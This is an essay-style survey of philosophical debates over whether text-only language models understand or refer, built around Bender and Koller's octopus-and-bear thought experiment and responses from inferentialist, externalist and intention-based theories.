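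Piantadosi and Hill's most persuasive example is "postage stamp". A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or make them too small to see, or larger than a house for very large packages. Intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody who understands the term has considered all these cases, so its meaning can't come from a stock of known referents. The role of a stamp stays roughly the same in every case, in that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards came along, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

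"Weapon" and "spear" resemble "postage stamp" in this respect. An icicle or a snapped ski pole would be a spear for A's purposes because of what she could do with it. But if zoologists discovered that the animals we call bears had never harmed anyone, and that every story of an attack was a hoax, those animals would still be bears, though much of what we infer from the word would be false. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this by calling reference "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's conceptual role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. Their examples therefore show that meaning does not always require reference, but a defender of Bender and Koller can reply that the meaning of "bear" does.

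They also need to explain how a model could learn conceptual roles from text. They argue that text carries traces of people's concepts because those concepts produced it, much as the moon's movements carry traces of gravity. They cite a 1980 result by the physicist Norman Packard and colleagues, who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with several dimensions from a series of measurements along only one. They also cite AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts how proteins fold. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often arranged the surrounding parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. Both examples show that a learner can recover things missing from its data. But AlphaFold learned from the structures of actual proteins, which are more like physical objects than like written descriptions of them.

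Piantadosi and Hill think a model's words can have meaning without meaning everything they mean to people. The octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but people once didn't know that water is H₂O, and "water" still meant something to them. They also think that good answers are not enough to show meaning, because conceptual role depends on how a system's internal states relate to each other. One has to examine those states, not just the training data or architecture. If they are right, Bender and Koller cannot rule out meaning on the grounds that a model has only read text, and one good reply about a bear is not enough to establish it.

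William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, defended a similar theory long before ChatGPT. His *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* argues, against Searle, that syntax is enough for the semantics that understanding needs. By "syntax" he means all the relations among a system's own symbols, not just grammar. Other philosophers add a second, external factor to meaning, but Rapaport thinks the internal one explains how someone understands language from her own point of view. When A sees the bear, for example, her eyes send signals to her brain, and she then connects the word "bear" with something else in her head.

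On that account, though, A's internal symbols include the effects of seeing a bear, while a text-only model's come only from words. Rapaport's theory might therefore support the claim that a robot understands more easily than the claim that the octopus does. Rapaport is cautious about current systems, and writes in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (2025) that it is "not at all clear" that they understand natural language. But he doesn't think the phrase "stochastic parrot" shows that they don't. At the lowest level, a human brain fires neurons, and almost everyone agrees that this somehow yields meaning, so describing a process at that level doesn't settle whether it yields meaning.

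### What would show that a system understands

In *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson, of the Swedish research institute RISE, say that critics of language models wrongly assume that language, meaning and understanding are each a single, uniform phenomenon. They ask what it takes to understand "door". Someone may use the word correctly in sentences, or be able to point to a door. If a person with her arms full calls out "door!", a listener who answers "yes, it is" knows what a door is but has missed the request. Another listener might misunderstand her words but still help her by taking what she is carrying.

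They use such cases to distinguish four kinds of understanding. Structural understanding lets someone produce coherent language, referential understanding lets her pick out the thing described, social understanding lets her work out what people want, and performative understanding lets her carry out the action. A text-only model is built for structural understanding, and they see no theoretical reason not to count that as real understanding. They agree that the model could not recognize a bear or swing a stick.

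This is sensible, but Bender and Koller could accept most of it by granting that a model has structural understanding and saying that their paper was about the other kinds. Sahlgren and Carlsson therefore also attack the definition of understanding as recovering a speaker's intent. Their example is a simple chatbot that books restaurant tables by sorting users' messages into a few predefined intents and following a plan of its own. They argue that the definition absurdly implies this chatbot understands language more fully than a model that nearly matches people at reading comprehension. The example is weaker than they suppose, because matching a message to a label such as "wants a table" is much less than working out what someone wants, and Bender and Koller never claimed the two were the same.

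Sahlgren and Carlsson's more radical claim is that there is no further fact to look for. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we credit something with beliefs and desires when simpler explanations of its behavior become too cumbersome. We can explain a piece of wood by its physical properties and, usually, a chainsaw by its functions. But when a robot doorman hears "door!", sees the boxes and opens the door, the natural explanation is that he understood. "Understanding", they say, is a word we use for the complexity of such a system, not for something additional in it. They argue that their opponents must identify something people do with language that nobody could do with structural understanding alone.

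In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) use a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what they regard as a plain observation, that people ask ChatGPT questions and it understands and answers them. Their second premise is that some mental capacities imply others. Whoever understands a question knows what its words mean, whoever reliably answers questions on a topic knows something about it, and whoever knows something believes it. They also hold that answering is an action, and that actions come with intentions and intentions with goals.

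They insist that this is an argument from evidence, not a theory of what understanding is. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility that he is innocent does not weaken the case. Likewise, they say, the octopus and the Chinese room show at most that good conversation could mislead us, which we already knew. They would ignore the octopus altogether, given how little the reactions of "a few linguists and philosophers" to an odd little story weigh against billions of exchanges between hundreds of millions of people and ChatGPT.

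The argument then depends on how well people can tell what has a mind. Cappelen and Dever would put our accuracy well above 99 percent, since we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbor for a machine. They discuss ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules, and say that anyone it fooled soon noticed. But people built up this record when fluent conversation always came from other people, so it is weak evidence of how well they will judge a system that has learned from the writing of millions of people. ELIZA and automated phone menus are closer comparisons, and people saw through those because they were bad at conversation. Cappelen and Dever are right that a thought experiment shouldn't outweigh all other evidence. But the same human habit of hearing a mind behind fluent words is at work in each of the billions of exchanges, so they are not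 independent checks.

### Two castaways or the whole internet

Many readers find it obvious that the octopus could not help A, and Sahlgren and Carlsson suspect this is because the story is so small in scale. They agree that an octopus that had heard only A and B could not go beyond what A and B talk about. But if it had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for 20 years, they ask, would it still be so unrealistic for it to say something reasonably creative about sticks and bears?

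The octopus has far less text to learn from than a language model does. If the two castaways exchanged 2,000 words a day, they would need about 1.4 million years to write a trillion words, and developers train models on more than that. Variety probably matters even more. Two people on tropical islands have little reason to mention bears, whereas the web has hunting manuals, accident reports, veterinary anatomy and arguments about which wood makes the best walking stick. Nobody can tell what a learner could extract from all that text by imagining an octopus that has only small talk to learn from; they have to try it.

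Bender and Koller stipulate that the octopus may listen for as long as it likes. This protects their definition of meaning from the objection that the octopus heard too little text, but it doesn't protect their prediction that the octopus would fail to help A. The prediction seems plausible because of the story, and readers who imagined too little text when they read it have no good reason to trust that impression.

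More text would not help a learner that merely memorized it. Guerzhoy suggests that the octopus could instead use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two theories if all else is equal. It could consider every possible theory of the world above the sea and settle on the simplest one that explains the messages. He compares the octopus to an astronomer, who starts with moving lights in the sky and no idea what moves them.

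One common way to make "simplest" precise is to choose the theory T that minimizes

L(T) + L(D | T)

where D is the data, L(T) is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down, and L(D | T) is the number of further bits it takes to record whatever the theory fails to predict. A transcript of all the messages leaves nothing to record but is enormously long. A one-line theory is short but leaves almost everything to record. Guerzhoy's history of astronomy contains a case of this trade-off. A sun-centered model without epicycles, the small extra circles that astronomers added to make their predictions fit, would have been much simpler than its Earth-centered rivals, but it would also have predicted worse. Copernicus used epicycles too.

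The best compromise might describe the world. For example, if the messages compare the lengths of 1,000 objects (this stick is longer than that one, the spear is longer than the stick), there are 499,500 pairs. A learner could store an answer for each pair, or it could store one number for each object and compare the numbers. The second method needs far less storage and also gives answers for pairs that nobody has mentioned. A learner that uses it has in effect discovered length, because that was the most compact way to predict the sentences.

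The formula for training a language model does not contain L(T), however, so it rewards good predictions without penalizing long theories. Any preference for simple theories must come from elsewhere, such as the model's limited size or the way training searches for better parameters. And the shortest theory of a body of text need not be a theory of what the text describes. BERT, for example, did well on comprehension tests by counting shared words, which is simpler than understanding the text. Guerzhoy concludes only that nobody has yet said clearly what, if anything, prevents a learner from getting a model of the world out of observations alone.

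### A web of words about nothing

We could replace every noun, verb and adjective in the ten inferences about spears with a nonsense word. "If a stick is stiff and has a point, it will serve as a spear" might become "If a dax is blick and has a tove, it will glim as a wug." If the replacements are consistent, the derivation is still valid, but nothing in it is about bears, and the same pattern might fit some other subject. According to the objection, a system that has only the pattern therefore isn't talking about anything.

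Some inferentialists answer that their theory has always included a speaker's relations to the world, not just relations among words. In a passage reprinted in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Gilbert Harman, one of the theory's main modern proponents, writes that conceptual role "must be conceived nonsolipsistically", meaning that it includes a thinker's relations to the world around her. Vladimír Havlík's *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also acknowledges that inferentialism needs some interaction with the world. Saying "this is a cat" connects a perception to a word, and other sentences connect words to the actions that follow. On this version of the theory, A's understanding of "bear" includes saying "bear" when she sees one, and her understanding of "brace the spear" includes bracing it.

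This answer saves the theory but weakens the case that the octopus understands. A text-only model never says "bear" because it sees one, or moves an arm in response to the word. It therefore fits the version of inferential role semantics that escapes the objection less well than the version the objection was aimed at. Piantadosi and Hill can still say that a web of connections this rich gives some meaning, and that perception would add more. But that would be only partial understanding, and the missing part looks important for "bear".

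Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, accept the closed web more readily. They follow Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who explains meaning through the norms that speakers hold each other to and rejects the idea that language mirrors the world. They argue that training on human feedback brings something like those norms into a model, and they propose that truth, for such a model, is a matter of consensus. This is uncomfortable in the bear case, because many people believe that bears cannot run downhill, and A would be unwise to act on that belief however many people shared it.

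### Text about bears, and bears

That example also raises the worry that a model tracks what people write rather than how things are. Michael, whom Rapaport quotes, asks whether one is more likely to come across "pigs fly" or "pigs walk". To predict text well, a model has to account for idioms, fairy tales and popular mistakes, and correcting them would make its predictions worse.

In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Henrique Gomes and Vasudev Shyam (2024) reject the choice between tracking words and tracking things. They point out that people have put centuries of observation and experiment into their texts, so a learner that tracks the texts closely also tracks a good deal of the world. They add that knowledge does not need direct contact with its object, since what someone already knows can serve as evidence for further knowledge, just as observation can. For example,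 people learn most of what they know about bears without direct contact with one.

It would be a mistake to treat the two as equivalent, since a ranger who doubts a book can go and look.

A text-only model cannot check what it reads against real bears, so where some writers were wrong, it can only compare them with other writers. But this affects what the model knows about bears more than what it means by "bear". If Piantadosi and Hill are right that text carries traces of human concepts, a model that recovers the common human concept of a bear, mistakes included, has recovered roughly what people mean by the word.

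Philosophers who tie meaning to intention will not accept this either. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a model's words mean nothing because it cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, and rejects conceptual roles as a substitute. But it grants that readers can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from such outputs, so A could survive by following meaningless advice. Piantadosi and Hill reply that a model's words do come from internal states with conceptual roles, which is one sense of intending something, and that models probably also do some rudimentary planning. The claim about planning is a conjecture that researchers would have to test.

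### Too many systems that understand

If using words correctly is enough for understanding, then a system that looks up every reply in a gigantic table may count as understanding, which nobody wants to accept. Among supporters of the view, Piantadosi and Hill can exclude the table because its entries do not interact with one another as concepts do. Cappelen and Dever can say that correct use is only evidence of understanding, and that learning the system uses a table would outweigh it. Sahlgren and Carlsson have the most difficulty excluding the table, because they hold that a difference with no effect on behavior need not concern us.

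Simple systems that have the right internal relations are a harder problem for Piantadosi and Hill. They write that a symbol means AND only if it interacts in the right way with symbols such as TRUE and FALSE. A simple logic chip meets that condition. One can reply that the chip's symbol does mean "and", and that understanding takes a much larger network, in which "and" connects with thousands of other concepts. That seems to be the best reply, but it makes understanding depend on how much of the network a system has, and no one has said how much is enough to understand "bear".

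## The view that a model's words can refer to bears without perception

Reference looks essential for the word "bear", although Piantadosi and Hill call it optional. Some philosophers therefore defend language models by arguing that "bear" in a model's advice may refer to bears although the model has never perceived one. Most people who mention Napoleon or enriched uranium have never perceived either, but we still take their words to refer.

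The argument relies on semantic externalism, the theory that a word's reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history and how other people use it. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s with human speakers in mind.

### Elms, beeches and grizzlies

Hilary Putnam, one of the theory's founders, could not tell an elm from a beech, and said his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet his word "elm" still referred to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. If he had pointed at an elm and said "That is a beech," he would have been wrong, which is possible only if "beech" already referred to beeches. Since nothing in his head distinguished the two kinds of tree, something outside it must have determined which kind each word referred to.

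Putnam (1973) proposed that speakers divide the labor of language. A few people know how to recognize elms. Everyone else can use the word without that skill because they cooperate with these experts, and they use "elm" to mean whatever the experts would call an elm. A hiker who cannot tell a grizzly from a black bear relies on experts in the same way. If she shouts "Grizzly!" at a brownish black bear, she is mistaken about the animal, but her word still means grizzlies.

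In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke described how a name passes along a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who use the name with other people. Someone far down the chain may have heard of the physicist Richard Feynman in a marketplace and forgotten who told him. He may also be unable to say how Feynman differs from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. He still refers to Feynman when he uses the name, because the chain leads back to Feynman.

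Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there. Now suppose two castaways on Twin Earth send exactly the messages that A and B send in the octopus test, but about animals that only look and behave like bears. The octopus on their cable ends up in the same internal state as ours. If externalism applies to octopuses, ours refers to bears and theirs refers to the look-alikes, and neither could discover the difference by listening.

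### Whether a model belongs to a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, brought these ideas to researchers who build language models. They compare two copies of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants happen to trace one in the sand, and a logic student named Luke sends the other as a text message. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but his word "Peano" still refers to Giuseppe Peano, even though the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. The ants' marks don't refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to Luke having learned the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

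A language model trained on the same article can produce the same sentence. It has no experience of Peano, but neither does Luke, so lack of experience cannot stop the model's word from referring. On the externalist view, the history of the words in its training text fixes what they refer to, whether or not whoever uses them can trace that history. The web's sentences about bears go back to bears through hunters, rangers and people who copied from them.

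This contradicts Bender and Koller less than it seems to. They argued that a model cannot learn the relation between words and things from form. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words refer to things, and they point out this difference themselves. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke would misidentify him. Similarly, the octopus could use a word that refers to bears without having learned what it refers to.

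Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model belongs to our speech community. They take the fact that it converses in ordinary ways as some initial evidence that it does. Membership may also require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but connections between words are what a language model is best placed to learn.

It is harder to settle what intentions a speaker needs in order to refer. If referring to Peano meant intending to pick out whoever fits one's beliefs about him, Luke would have referred to Gödel. If it meant consciously deciding to follow one's community, small children could not refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen think it plausible that a speaker needs only an implicit intention to use the word in line with its history. They don't claim to know whether models have such an intention, but they ask that we not set the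 standard higher for models than for children.

They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. In time he writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would say that Izzy refers to Peano, though he has perceived as little of the world as the octopus has of the islands. The example is good evidence that referring to something doesn't require perceiving it. But Izzy is human and wants to get out, so he presumably has intentions, and his case doesn't settle whether a system without intentions can refer.

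### Five kinds of grounding

Mandelkern and Linzen are concerned with public words, whereas *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) is about what goes on inside a model. Harnad's grounding problem was about symbols, but a neural network computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether any of a model's vectors could be about bears in their own right, and not just because a person interprets them that way.

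People who say that a model lacks "grounding" may mean quite different things, so Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five uses of the term. In the case of "bear", they come to this:

- Referential grounding connects the system's representation of "bear" to actual bears.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to the system's stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the look of a bear or the motion of backing away.
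- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "animal" and "claws".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by "bear".
- Epistemic grounding connects the word to a store of facts about bears.

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. A stored image or a database entry still needs something to make it about bears, and a web of related words might fit some other subject, as the sentences about daxes and wugs could.

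To explain referential grounding, they borrow from theories that philosophers developed for animal minds. These theories have two main requirements. The first is that an internal state carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But a representation, unlike smoke, can be mistaken, so the second requirement is a history of selection or learning that gave the state the job of carrying that information. For example, evolution kept certain cells in the visual part of the brain because they respond to edges. When such a cell fires and there is no edge, it has failed at its job, and we can say that it misrepresents.

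A language model could satisfy the first requirement indirectly, through the writing of people who have met bears. The second is harder to satisfy, because next-word prediction trains a model only to predict the next word correctly, even when that word completes a popular mistake, such as the belief that bears cannot run downhill.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback can supply what is missing. Developers ask raters to prefer truthful answers, among other things, so an answer about bears succeeds or fails depending on what bears are like. Internal states that help the model give true answers survive this training because of the information they carry. A model that then says bears cannot run downhill has failed at something its training selected it to do. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps the two requirements and argues that models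 can meet both without images or a body.

But raters reward what they believe to be true. If all of them believed the downhill story, training would strengthen the states that produce it, and no encounter with a bear would correct the error. It would then be just as natural to say that the function of those states is to please raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a representation can be wrong most of the time, as when a prey animal flees from harmless noises because missing one predator is worse than many false alarms. In that example, though, the animal's response evolved through selection by real predators.

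Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a similar objection. He argues that this kind of theory is credible because of how well it explains creatures that had to find food and escape danger, and that it explains much less about systems selected for adequate language. On his view, a model's connection to the world is entirely borrowed from human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that people borrow too, since they can think about uranium without having handled any. That answer is fair for a single word but less convincing for a system that has borrowed every word. In a Brains Blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call this complete dependence a substantial difference from the biological case.

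They also suggest that a model's internal states may have content that doesn't match human concepts. A state that becomes active whenever the model writes "bear" might represent something we have no word for, such as the kinds of things that tend to go wrong on camping trips in stories. The public word "bear" could then refer to bears even though the state that produced it was about something else.

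Even if all this is right, it does not refute Bender and Koller's 2020 argument, which was about models that only predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative case for those models. Their case is most plausible in narrow domains with fixed rules, such as board games, and less plausible for an encounter with a bear.

### Words without intentions

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reject this approach. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), they argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

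Their main example is a woman called Sita, who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is, so they assume she is talking about the equipment. Most people would still judge that what Sita said is false. Her listeners' interpretation would make it true, so her own intention must settle the meaning of "bat".

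"Bear" is ambiguous too, since it can mean an investor who expects prices to fall. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the problem extends beyond ambiguous words. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages with different meanings, so something has to connect a particular use to one of them. They think the speaker's beliefs and intentions do this, even when they are implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and what she said depends on which concept led her to speak.

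Nothing in a language model plays that role, they argue. A program chooses the model's tokens for efficiency, and they often don't match units of meaning. The model has the same vector for both senses of "bat". It is trained only on which tokens follow which, so any implicit beliefs it may have are about tokens. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in a language model's numbers indicates that they stand for language.

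The claim about "bat" is true only of the first step of processing. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how a language model then computes representations that depend on context. It can therefore be in one state when it writes "bear" in a sentence about claws and in another when the sentence is about share prices, and that difference is at least somewhat like the difference between Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer that any set of vectors, however detailed, is open to many interpretations, but the same is true of any pattern of activity in Sita's brain. They need to explain what gives her concepts their content and why nothing comparable could do the same for a model.

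### The answer to deference

Externalists might reply that a model needs no intentions about bats or bears, because it can defer to the people whose words it learned, as Putnam deferred to the botanists. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but argue that deferring itself requires an intention. They cite Kripke, who wrote that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. On this account, a model that cannot intend to defer does not defer, whatever the history of its training text.

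They add that a general intention to talk like everyone else would not be enough, because everyone else uses "bat" for two different things. They allow an exception when someone reports another person's words. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, and reports that "someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", the earlier speaker's intention determines which kind of bat her report is about. They consider such cases rare among people. For a model they might be the normal case, except that there are usually millions of earlier speakers instead of one. But when the sentence is about charging and claws, nearly all of those speakers used "bear" to mean the animal.

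The dispute comes down to three claims that cannot all be true:

1. A word refers only if its producer intends, at least implicitly, to use it as other speakers do.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. When a language model writes "bear" in its advice to A, the word refers to bears.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give up the third. They must then say that a model which writes "Bears cannot run downhill" has said nothing, and therefore nothing false. They explain why the words seem meaningful with what they call ersatz meaning, in which readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the words and choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something.

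Mandelkern and Linzen find a modest form of the first claim plausible, so if they want to keep the third, they must deny the second and explain what an implicit intention is in a neural network. Cappelen and Dever deny the first in their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They hold that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it, whether or not the system has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad", so if a famous boxer is the main source of the information associated with it, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't need the first claim either, because they use selection to explain what Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain by intention.

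The first claim seems the weakest of the three. In Kripke's example, the owner of the aardvark has a new purpose for the name, which breaks the chain. It does not follow that a producer with no purpose of its own also breaks it. Kripke does state the stronger condition, but he was describing people, who always have some purpose when they use a name, so he did not need to decide what happens when a producer has none.

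### A trail sign, a parrot and a model

Whether a sentence is about bears is a separate question from whether its producer understands it, including when the producer is a language model. A trail sign that reads "Bears in this area. Do not run." is about bears, and it would be false if there were none. The board it is painted on still understands nothing. A parrot that has learned "Look out, a bear!" from a ranger doesn't understand the warning either, though people may disagree about whether its words refer to bears or merely sound like words that do.

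The externalists Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself does. Coelho Mollo and Millière, also externalists, say explicitly that they are not claiming models understand anything, and note that the brain cells that represent edges do not understand edges. Citing either paper as proof that language models understand bears therefore overstates its claims.

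A model differs from the sign because nobody wrote its sentences beforehand, as when it composes new advice about a cliff and a broken stick. The sign means what the ranger meant. Similarly, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* means what Rachel Carson meant, because the copier doesn't change her text. If someone copied the book by hand so carelessly that the sentences changed, the result might no longer carry her meaning.

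Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) argue that a model's sentences can inherit meaning from its training text, because the process that produces them is sensitive to whether the text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary community whose language has the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. They argue that a model trained on that community's writing would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English, so it can't have been responding to meaning. This objection may work against Lederman and Mahowald, but it doesn't work against Mandelkern and Linzen. An externalist will say that the model's words refer to whatever the community's words refer to, just as people on Earth and Twin Earth refer to different things despite being in the same internal state.

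### From reference to understanding

The two octopuses refer to different animals, if they refer at all, but they send the same, equally good replies, so we can't detect the difference in reference from their advice. Similarly, if the history of GPT-2's training text was enough to make its words refer, then "Take one stick and punch the bear" was about bears just as much as any later model's sensible plan. So GPT-2's failure was not evidence that its words lacked reference, nor is the improvement since 2019 evidence that models have gained it.

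*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises a related worry that the externalist account risks making reference too thin, nothing more than a link from a word through the training text to some object. According to the podcast episode *Hilary Putnam on Linguistic Meaning (Part Two)*, Putnam himself thought a speaker must also have a stereotype, a rough and possibly false picture of the kind of thing the word refers to, before others will count her as understanding it. His own stereotype was the same for elms and beeches, and that was good enough. By this standard, a language model that can describe a large, furry, dangerous animal easily qualifies as understanding "bear".

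The standard for reference is so low because other people make up for what a speaker doesn't know. Putnam could talk about elms because botanists could identify them. In A's emergency, the correspondent can't rely on experts and has to have the knowledge itself. Understanding therefore requires more than reference, starting with knowledge of bears and sticks. The system must also use that knowledge to reach its advice, since a system that produced the right plan by chance would not have understood the problem.

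Philosophers disagree about whether anything more is necessary. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the system would also need to mean something by its words. Cojocariu thinks it would need a living creature's encounter with things that matter to it, and he concludes that no test in language can distinguish a grounded system from one that is only very good with words. If he is right, A's message could not have tested whether the octopus, or anyone else on the cable, was grounded.

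## Whether a good answer could come from recall and surface patterns

A good reply may be evidence that A's correspondent worked out the advice from what it knows about bears, sticks and A's situation, though it cannot show whether the words refer to bears. The correspondent may instead have repeated advice it had read, or filled in the usual form of a survival tip with words that tend to go with "bear" and "stick". In either case, it would not have kept track of the woman, the animal and the sticks.

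### How much a good answer should count

A good answer favors understanding over recall only if understanding makes it more likely. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

P(good answer | understanding) / P(good answer | recall)

The bar means "given". The first probability is how often a system that works out its answers would answer well, and the second is how often a system that only recalls would. Someone who sees a good answer should multiply her earlier odds that the system understands by this ratio.

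Many web pages explain what to do on meeting a bear on a trail, so a system that recalls them will answer that question nearly as well as one that understands. Recall should do much worse on a question about a bear, a tent pole, a bag of flour and a bicycle pump, because probably nobody has written about that combination. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Question | Good answer, given understanding | Good answer, given recall | Ratio for a good answer | Ratio for a bad answer |
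|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock survival question | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar set of objects | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.22 |

A person who starts at 50 percent ends at 51 percent after a good answer to the stock question, and at 89 percent after a good answer to the unfamiliar question about the flour and the pump. A person who starts at 5 percent rises to about 30 percent after a good answer to the unfamiliar question, which is a big change but still leaves her doubtful.

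A bad answer to the stock question halves the odds that a model understands what it says, while a good answer raises them by only about 6 percent. This may be why readers found GPT-2's hopeless replies so revealing, and it is a reason to be less impressed when a later model answers the same question well.

A's request is closer to the stock question than it looks. The textbook *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that language models can learn affordances (what people can do with objects) mostly because their training text mentions them. Few tools appear in text more often than sticks. People have also written a good deal about this request since 2020, so a recent model may have been trained on both the question and several proposed answers.

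The ratio also depends on what "understanding" means. If it means only that the word "bear" refers to bears, the ratio is 1 for every question, however unusual the objects it mentions.

### A table of every reply

In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. The number of sensible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite, because only so many words fit in an hour. Programmers would write down every sensible opening message with a sensible reply to it, then every sensible next message with a reply to that, and so on until the conversations last an hour. The machine would find the conversation so far in the table and print the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, on bears or any other subject, but Block thinks that it obviously has no intelligence of its own and that any intelligence its replies display belongs to the programmers.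 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a similar machine in 1956.

Block concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's behavior and how the system produces it. He did not claim that only one kind of inner process could count as intelligent.

The table would need far more storage than a real language model has. Suppose A may be holding any five of 1,000 common objects, which gives about 8 trillion combinations. With ten dangerous animals and 100 kinds of place to meet them, she could send about 8 quadrillion different requests, even without varying the wording. At 500 bytes a reply, the table would take up about 4 billion gigabytes. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. If a model of that size answered well across the whole range of requests, it couldn't be looking up the answers and would have to use some procedure far shorter than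 a list of them.

But the storage limit rules out only the complete table. A single stored pattern, such as "make yourself look large, make noise and back away slowly", would give a passable reply to a great many of those requests, and a short procedure may still be crude. To find out whether a model relies on such patterns, researchers have to ask questions on which the patterns give the wrong answer.

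### Whether the 2020 predictions failed

In 2020, Gwern Branwen got reasonable advice about the bear from GPT-3. He later wrote that language models could already solve all of Bender and Koller's prompts that year, and in his view the pair's predictions had failed almost immediately.

The original GPT-3 was a suitable system to test because it had learned only by predicting text, without pictures or human grading. Its training text ended in October 2019, about nine months before the octopus paper appeared, so it did not include the paper's example. It probably did include plenty of advice about bears, though. Branwen also had to reword his prompts until good answers appeared, so he supplied some of the judgment himself.

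Others who thought the paper was wrong replied to Branwen that models had refuted only one of its specific claims, that a pure language model could not complete "three plus five equals". Even for that claim, they wondered what Bender and Koller had meant by "pure", since a model could surely memorize the sum. The remaining claims concern models trained on particular kinds of data. Nobody has trained a model only on two castaways' messages and then asked it about a bear. A model trained only on Java code, with every trace of inputs and outputs removed, probably would fail to predict what a program prints. The critics found this true but uninteresting, because anyone who wanted a better model would give it more varied text.

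Branwen answered, correctly, that the castaways do not write only trivial notes. The paper mentions small talk to explain where the octopus does well, and it presents the catapult and the bear as new situations that a mere imitator of form could not handle. But the critics are right that one coaxed reply from GPT-3, on a subject as well covered as bears, is weak evidence against the paper's general claim.

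The blog post *polly wants a better argument* makes the same case, arguing that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. It adds that benchmarks test models on problems of similar difficulty, such as how to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. These successes refute the prediction that such models would have nothing useful to say. But the bottle trick and catapult plans are both popular on the web, so recall could account for the answers.

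Branwen also objected that the bear question has no right answer as it stands, because the right response to an attack depends on the species. The US National Park Service does give different advice for the two common North American species. It tells people attacked by a brown bear to play dead, lying flat on their stomachs with their hands clasped behind their necks, because fighting back usually makes such attacks worse. It tells people attacked by a black bear not to play dead, but to get to a car or building if they can and otherwise fight back with any object available, aiming at the bear's face.

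Branwen goes too far in concluding that there is no answer. The same guidance says to fight a brown bear too if its attack persists, and to fight any bear that has stalked its victim. So A's correspondent could have sent a short conditional reply, or asked what the bear looked like. But his objection does reveal a problem with how people have judged the replies. Bender and Koller never said what a good reply would contain, and most readers who found a later model's advice sensible were not bear experts. "Wave the sticks and hit it on the nose" sounds sensible, but following it could get someone killed by a startled grizzly. If readers accept whatever sounds sensible, replies produced by recall will pass more often and the likelihood ratio will fall. A reply that distinguishes the species gives better advice but isn't much stronger evidence of understanding, because a model could repeat the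 distinction from the guidance.

### Unfamiliar uses of familiar objects

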